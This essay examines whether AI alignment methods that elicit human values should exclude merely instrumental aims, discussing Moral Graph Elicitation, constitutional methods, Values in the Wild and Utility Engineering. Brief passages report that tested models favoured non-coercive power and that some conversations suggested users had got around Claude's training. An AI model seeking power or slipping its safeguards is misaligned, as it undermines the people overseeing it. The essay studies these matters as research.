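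The final-value reading best fits the researchers' stated aim of aligning AI with what people "really care about", because people do care about enjoying themselves. Strong evaluation leaves out simple enjoyments, but this matters less in the conversations they chose for the trial. A girl who asks whether to have an abortion needs advice about what matters most in her life, and a participant's fondness for crosswords would not help her. An assistant that also books holidays and suggests dinner would need to know what people simply like.

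### Discipline and curiosity

The exclusion of means is tested again later, when participants compare the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three kinds of values people gave in response to the question about the boy who won't do his homework: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that igniting curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline when motivation is the issue.

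In this method, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because it balances B with other important values. To help participants judge, GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. It did this step by step:

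1. It stated what the two values were really about. The fictional narrator had wanted to instil discipline in order to foster "a sense of achievement and personal growth".
2. It stated what the narrator had learned, that curiosity can be "a more powerful driver" of growth and achievement than discipline alone.
3. It revised the attentional policies one at a time. For example, guiding people towards their passions replaced strategies for instilling discipline.
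4. It combined the results into a story. The narrator has kept to strict routines but often feels exhausted and uninspired. A conversation with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of eager study, which no longer requires any discipline.

Each participant read three such stories, with the cards beside them, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person had become wiser. If a majority answered yes, the graph gained a link from one value to the other.

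In the story, discipline and curiosity both look like means to achievement. The narrator wanted discipline because it led to achievement, and gave it up after finding that curiosity worked better. Similarly, a man who drives to work because it is quick, and would take the train if it were quicker, does not value driving for its own sake. If the narrator later found that competing with friends led to even more achievement, the story would give no reason to stay curious.

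If the participants who submitted these cards valued discipline and curiosity only as means, the interview should have excluded both. If they also valued discipline as an end, the story explains why the narrator no longer needs it as a means but leaves out whatever else made it worth having.

One reply is that people may value curiosity and discipline both as ends and as means, the way Plato thought we value health. The narrator seems to enjoy learning about astronomy, whatever comes of it, so curiosity could be an end that also leads to achievement. The reply works less well for discipline. If discipline is also an end, the narrator has lost something by giving it up, and it is no longer obvious that the change was a gain in wisdom, since a wiser person might have kept some discipline for its own sake.

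A better reply is that discipline and curiosity are parts of the good that they share. The discipline card lists a "sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions" among its policies. Someone who trained every morning for a marathon may be proud of the training as well as the race. If a drug had let her finish in the same time without training, she would not have had the same achievement, so discipline is part of the achievement, as putting is part of a round of golf.

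Edelman and colleagues give examples of both relations when they argue that preference rankings cannot easily represent people's reasons. A person may value family "as part of" a flourishing life, or put health first "in order to" be present for their children. A values card has no separate place to record this difference either.

If discipline and curiosity are both parts of achievement, however, it is odd to say that one of them gets at the shared good "more effectively", as Klingefjord and colleagues do, just as it would be odd to say that putting gets at a round of golf more effectively than driving does. The reply should instead be that the narrator has learned what achievement consists in. A young man may think that being a good friend means doing favours, and find out later that it has more to do with listening. He has learned more about what friendship is, not a more efficient way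 to produce it. The researchers' definition of "wiser" allows for this, since it includes clarifying what was really important about the earlier value.

So the method can avoid the difficulty, but this story mostly doesn't. The word "driver" and the description of curiosity as something that can "lead to" growth and achievement both concern cause and effect. The wording is also GPT-4's, and the participants who submitted the discipline card may have had quite different reasons. The people who voted yes may have thought only that the narrator had found a better way to get things done. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories can't guarantee that participants understand "wiser" as intended. They could check by asking participants whether discipline would still matter in a boy who did all his homework out of curiosity.

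Strong evaluation gives a different reason to count discipline as a value. Many people look up to a disciplined life and look down on an idle one, so discipline could count even if they also want it for what it achieves. But the monk's fasting would then count as a value too, even though he fasts only as a means.

Participants considered the third value in the example, fostering a healthy family environment, neither wiser nor less wise than igniting curiosity. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, someone who moved from curiosity to family would be making a "shift in focus", having decided that a different fundamental good was important. Two values can therefore be a less wise and a wiser version of the same concern only if both serve or belong to the same fundamental good. This resembles Keeney's method, in which means objectives lead up to fundamental ones, except that nobody has to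 say what the fundamental goods are for. The comparison does not require the regress argument's last member. The researchers think people can see that one step was an improvement without agreeing on any ultimate justification.

### Contexts and conditions

Every link in a moral graph holds for a particular context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The context may be a condition that a thing must meet to be good at all, or just an occasion on which the value is relevant. Only the first is conditional value, the kind that Kant thought happiness has.

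A doctor's gentleness in giving bad news is relevant only when there is bad news to give. It keeps its value when she is alone with an X-ray, but she has nobody to be gentle with. The value of bluntness, by contrast, is conditional, because someone can be blunt without it being good. A novelist may welcome bluntness from an editor who has read her draft, but the same bluntness towards a grieving widow would not be good at all. Kant sees the fraudster's happiness in the same way.

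Klingefjord and colleagues mostly describe contexts as occasions for using a value. They say that people often disagree because their circumstances differ, as when one person is single and another has a family of 12, and that averaging their values would lose the knowledge of which values are "most useful where". They also hope that contexts will stop a model from pushing one value too hard, since a new context may call for a different value later in the same conversation. Both claims are about when to use a value, and neither implies that the value is worth nothing the rest of the time.

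The links themselves have the wrong form to express conditional value. A link states a comparison:

in context c, value A is wiser than value B.

A claim of conditional value concerns a single thing x, and in the notation used for Moore's definition it would say that

V(x, c) > 0 only if a certain condition holds in c.

Igniting curiosity can be wiser than instilling discipline when a boy lacks motivation, but discipline can still be worth something to him. If participants judge curiosity wiser in that context, it doesn't follow that curiosity is good only there, because they may never have compared the two values in another context.

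The trial also produced some evidence about how well values transfer from one question to another. Participants saw a mix of values given for their own question and for the other two, and selected those they thought wise to apply to their own. They chose 38.2 per cent of the values from their own question and 38.3 per cent of those from the others, so a value stated while thinking about abortion does not seem to be tied to abortion. But the software had picked values similar to the participant's own, which probably made those from the other questions look more relevant than randomly selected ones would have. The result also concerns whole questions, while the links depend on narrower contexts such as distress or lack of motivation.

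The participant whose card read "Religious Adherence" accepted it only for fellow Christians, which is a real condition on the value of devotion and not just on its relevance to the conversation. For her, a Muslim's devotion, however sincere, lacks the value that a Christian's has.

A label such as "when advising a Christian" would give her what she asked for in conversations with Christians, but it would leave out her reason. In a conversation with a Muslim, the chatbot could follow another participant's card and encourage him in his faith, which is what she objected to. The researchers may be right not to let her decide that for everyone. But to record what she values accurately, the card would need to include her condition as part of the value, not only as a note about when to use it.

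Even such a condition would not make her value instrumental, since she may care about a Christian's faithfulness entirely for its own sake.

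## How other AI methods treat instrumental values

Unlike most AI methods, Moral Graph Elicitation has a step for removing merely instrumental aims. Most projects that collect people's wishes for AI, or look for values in what AI systems write, record ends and means without marking which is which. Two projects distinguish them more carefully, one by testing whether a model's preferences for means follow from its preferences for outcomes, and the other by asking the public about objectives and experts about how to reach them.

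### Statements and votes

In 2023, 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Klingefjord and colleagues later compared this method with their own.

Huang and colleagues do not define "value", which they list among several contested terms. They wanted to capture the public's preferences about how the model should behave, which can concern ends or means. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything.

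Nobody had to say why they wanted a rule. The researchers supplied some examples to start the process, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". One voter might agree with this because she thinks helping people is good in itself, and another because a helpful chatbot would save him time.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose votes tended to differ, and gave each statement s a score for "group-aware consensus":

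GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B accepted would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off. If people disagree more about how to reach their goals than about the goals themselves, this step would remove many means. But it would also remove contested ends and keep any means that nobody objects to.

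The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the constitution of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Both constitutions mixed ends with means, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether to separate them.

### Reasons behind preferences

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that also uses people's reasons. They note that a choice between two replies can have many explanations. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both replies politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the second reply because the first seemed a little snarky, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A researcher might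 have guessed instead that the annotator preferred the second reply for its detail, since it is longer.

The method draws "contextual" principles from reasons like this one. It draws "general" principles from survey answers about how AI should behave, which people wrote without reference to any particular reply. The distinction is about where a principle comes from, so either kind could express an end or a means.

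A language model first rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more principles. Software groups similar principles together, a language model summarises each group, and the best-scoring summaries go into the constitution. None of these steps involves asking what a principle is for, but some annotators state the purpose anyway. One preferred a reply that first outlined how it would explain a topic, and the language model derived the principle "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness". The outline is a means to helpfulness, so a developer who kept the whole sentence would know to skip the outline when it didn't help.

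The scoring step could easily lose this information. Bell and colleagues score a contextual principle by how well it predicts which reply people preferred:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

A principle that applies to only 9 comparisons and predicts all of them correctly scores 0.5, while one that applies to 91 and predicts 80 correctly scores 0.8. This is a sensible way to find principles that matter often. But a means can predict people's choices as well as the end it serves, and perhaps better, because it is easier to see whether a reply contains an outline than whether it will help anyone. The constitution could therefore keep a principle that favors outlines and leave out one that favors helpfulness.

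The two sources of principles differ in content. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the general statements and 0.7 per cent of the annotators' reasons, while words related to directness appeared in 8.3 per cent of the statements and 14.2 per cent of the reasons. This does not establish that people state ends when they think about AI in general and means when they judge particular replies, because some people value plain speaking for its own sake, and someone may want an AI to protect privacy only because leaked data leads to fraud.

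In a survey of 51 people, 41 said they would personally prefer the new constitution to one inferred from preferences alone. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for those in either constitution. The survey doesn't show that the first group's preference was due to the reasons, because the new constitution also had general principles. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it, and those concerns came mostly from the general principles.

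### Why Full-Stack Alignment keeps the exclusion

Edelman and colleagues think that lists of principles give an AI too little to reason with. For example, they say that "The AI should be fun", a statement from Collective Constitutional AI, cannot be applied consistently. They prefer methods that begin with an account of what a value is. They write that if values are criteria that form part of living well, an interviewer should leave out criteria that are "merely instrumental to some further end", such as acquiring wealth.

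In 2024 this exclusion was part of the definition of a value, but *Full-Stack Alignment* presents it as one of four approaches. The other three require a value to be connected with people's actual practices, to hold up from many points of view, or to improve on an earlier value. The paper also changes the wording in one place, calling MGE's values "constitutive rather than instrumental". Read strictly, this would exclude health, which most people value both as an end and as a means. The paper says "merely instrumental" elsewhere, so "constitutive rather than instrumental" is probably a loose summary.

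The paper also gives a new reason for the exclusion, which is that organisations can replace what people care about, step by step, with things that are easier to measure. For example, a person joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection, but the company counts daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to represent values in a way that stops designers from confusing means with ends.

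This is a good reason to label instrumental values as instrumental, but a weaker reason to delete them. The company has to measure something, and if it recorded that daily visits matter only as a sign of connection, it would know when to stop trusting the count. Deleting instrumental values would also hide how they connect to people's ends, and the researchers criticise preference rankings for hiding the same thing.

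An appendix draws another reason from David Velleman's view that values are considerations which remain good from many standpoints, claiming that instrumental concerns lack this stability. Some do, such as needing a restaurant to be open tonight, but being able to read and having money are useful from nearly every standpoint. The paper's own example of a stable value is honesty, which it says tends to be useful to different people at different times. Stability therefore doesn't show whether something is valued as an end or as a means, though it may distinguish lasting concerns from passing ones.

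### Values in conversations with Claude

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, provides some evidence on stability. It defines a value as any "normative consideration" that appears to influence an AI's response to a subjective question. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a good reply depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled each value in these conversations in one to four words, and found 3,307 different values in the assistant's replies and 2,483 in the users' messages.

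Huang and colleagues instructed the model to look for values that the assistant endorsed, promoted or introduced. They did not tell it to consider whether a value was an end or a means. In one public conversation for which they show results, a user asks for shorter product titles for a website that sells artificial fruit and cakes. The model recorded the user's values as clarity, conciseness and efficiency. The user also wanted titles that search engines would favour, so conciseness was presumably a means to selling more products, and an MGE interviewer should have discarded it.

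The researchers grouped the assistant's values into five categories:

| Category | Share of all value labels | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, organising resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | logical consistency, careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | community, respect, cultural diversity |
| Protective | 13.9% | security, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | authenticity, autonomy, personal growth |

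The "practical" category includes standards of excellence, which a craftsman may care about for their own sake, so it doesn't match instrumental value. The protective category includes both security measures, which are usually means, and the prevention of harm. Software grouped the values by comparing the meanings of their labels, so the categories divide values by subject. Huang and colleagues found counterparts for all of Rokeach's 36 values but did not adopt his division into terminal and instrumental values.

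In a check of 80 conversations, human reviewers agreed with the labels for the assistant's values in 98.8 per cent of cases. They judged whether the labels fitted the conversations, so even perfect agreement would not show that the values were ends rather than means.

The study also measured how evenly each value appeared across tasks, by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency by the mean. A low result means that the value appears at a similar rate in every task. Among the users' values, efficiency scored 1.97, clarity 2.03 and authenticity 2.28, and the researchers describe all three as consistent across tasks. People usually want efficiency as a means to some other goal, so its consistency counts against the claim that instrumental concerns are unstable, although Velleman was thinking of different people's points of view and not of different tasks for a chatbot.

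Huang and colleagues had trouble deciding which values to attribute to Claude when it writes a prayer for someone. Religious devotion shapes the text, but it is unclear whether Claude values devotion. One could say the devotion is only a means of giving the user what she asked for. That would imply that Claude values helpfulness as an end, and the researchers avoid such claims by defining values through patterns in Claude's responses.

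### Testing preferences for means

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measure instrumental value directly. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, from a list of 500. They then looked for a set of numbers that would account for each model's choices. Each outcome o gets an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

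P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The function Φ turns the difference between the two utilities into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability is one half.

The researchers call a model's preferences instrumental if it values some states because they lead to desirable outcomes. To test for this, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states, and gave the probability of getting from each start to each finish. Suppose a runner either trains for a marathon or doesn't, and then either finishes or drops out. Training gives her a 70 per cent chance of finishing, and not training gives her 20 per cent. If R(t) is the value of a final state t, the value of a starting state s as a means is

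V(s) = Σ P(t | s) × R(t), adding over the final states.

If finishing is worth 1 and dropping out is worth 0, training is worth 0.7 and not training is worth 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues chose the final-state values that made these predictions fit the model's utilities as closely as possible. The remaining error was much smaller for more capable models. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the error stayed high, so the good fit did not come just from choosing the values freely.

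We would expect these results if the more capable models preferred means for the sake of their outcomes. But a model could also have learned to rate training highly in its own right from books and articles that praise it. People tend to praise training because it works, so the model's ratings would still fit the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones. A better test would be to tell the model that the marathon has been cancelled and see whether it still prefers that the runner train.

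A "final" state here is only the last state in a two-step scenario, and it may be a means to something else. The runner, for example, may want to finish in order to raise money for a hospice. As with Keeney's fundamental objectives, what counts as an end depends on where the researcher stops. The test also does not measure intrinsic value, since a model might value finishing because of how finishing relates to other things.

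Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The models moderately favoured power that did not involve force, and the more capable ones tended to disfavour coercive power. Researchers often worry that an AI would seek power as a means to its other goals. A correlation can't show whether a model favours power as a means or as an end, just as Schwartz's maps couldn't show why people wanted wealth. The scenarios with starting and final states are better suited to testing this.

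### Sea dikes and AI systems

In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) use both of Korsgaard's distinctions to argue that technology can embody values that are final but extrinsic. They reject the view of some philosophers that technology is neutral, meaning that a tool is only a means and any values come from the people who use it.

Kroes and van de Poel's main example is a sea dike, which protects people from floods. Being protected from floods is part of being safe, so they think a dike embodies the value of safety, and not merely usefulness. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut, which is clearly separate from any final value that cutting might serve, such as the health of a surgeon's patient.

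*How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* states their definition formally. An artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value because someone designed it to do so. If a storm threw up a bank of earth exactly like a dike, the bank would keep the sea out just as well, but it would not embody safety, because nobody designed it. An exact duplicate of the dike can therefore lack the value, so the value is extrinsic by Moore's definition, like the value of Lincoln's pen.

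It is less clear that the dike has final value. Safety may be worth having for its own sake, but the villagers might willingly replace their dike with an offshore barrier that protected them equally well. If so, "final" describes the safety and "extrinsic" describes the dike's connection with it, whereas Korsgaard applied both terms to the same thing. The definition can still hold despite this objection, because an artefact can be for the sake of a final value without having final value itself.

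Philosophers of technology have asked whether AI systems embody the values their designers intended, which is hard to check. Under one definition, a chatbot embodies honesty only if its developers designed it for honesty and the design can promote honesty. Behaving honestly would not be enough. *Values in the Wild* counts "historical accuracy" as a value, which fits Anthropic's aim of training an honest assistant. It also counts rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", which the researchers treated as possible signs that users had got around the model's training. Under that definition, Claude would not embody dominance, because nobody designed Claude for it.

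### The case for keeping instrumental aims

A person's views about means often contain practical knowledge. Suppose a man who once used a crisis chat says that the chatbot gave him a phone number in its first reply, so he felt dismissed and closed the window. He wants chatbots to wait before giving the number, but only as a means of keeping people in the conversation. An interviewer who recorded only his goal would write something like "people in distress should feel heard" and leave out his advice about when to give the number, which was the most useful thing he said.

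People who share an end can also disagree about how to reach it. Two mothers may both want their children to be safe online but disagree about whether a chatbot should report worrying messages to parents. If researchers don't record such disputes, the developer has to settle them without the public having a say.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, give a reason not to treat these opinions as values. They imagine Alice, who rates a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she prefers the replies she predicts will help most, but she has no medical training and her predictions may be wrong. If researchers take her ratings as a record of what she wants, they will preserve her mistakes. They may also miss how much she agrees with other people, because people who share an aim can still make different predictions about how to achieve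 it.

Konya and colleagues divided the work between the public and experts in a project on mental health. About 600 Americans helped to write the objectives and voted on them, and seven mental health experts refined the wording. The experts then helped to write chatbot rules that they expected to achieve the objectives. Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported each set of objectives. In an earlier project, which asked the public about a policy for chatbot behaviour, support had reached 76 per cent.

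The researchers suspect that separating objectives from predictions explains the difference. That may be part of it, but objectives are also more general than policies, and general statements are easier to agree with. In addition, the final sets included only objectives that more than 75 per cent of voters had supported.

The experts were much less sure about the means. They judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective, and the researchers subtracted the share who said "hurt" from the share who said "help". If four out of seven experts expected a rule to help and one expected it to hurt, it would score 3/7, or about 0.43. The rules' average scores across the objectives ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35. A rule can score low even if the experts agree, because it may help one objective and not affect the others. But a low score does suggest that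 the man's report about the phone number would have helped the experts.

People sometimes object to a means in itself, rather than because of the results they predict. A voter may think that a chatbot should never lie to a suicidal user, even if lying would keep the user talking. *Chain of Alignment* allows for such objections, because its objectives include values that limit how the chatbot may pursue good outcomes. An interviewer who discarded every remark about means would lose the voter's objection, even though she holds it for its own sake.

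The best way to keep instrumental aims is therefore to put them in a separate list, with a note of what each one is for. If a trial later found that giving the phone number early saved lives, the experts could change the rule about when to give it without asking the public to vote again on whether saving lives matters. With a single list of principles, a developer would have to guess which ones the new evidence could overturn.
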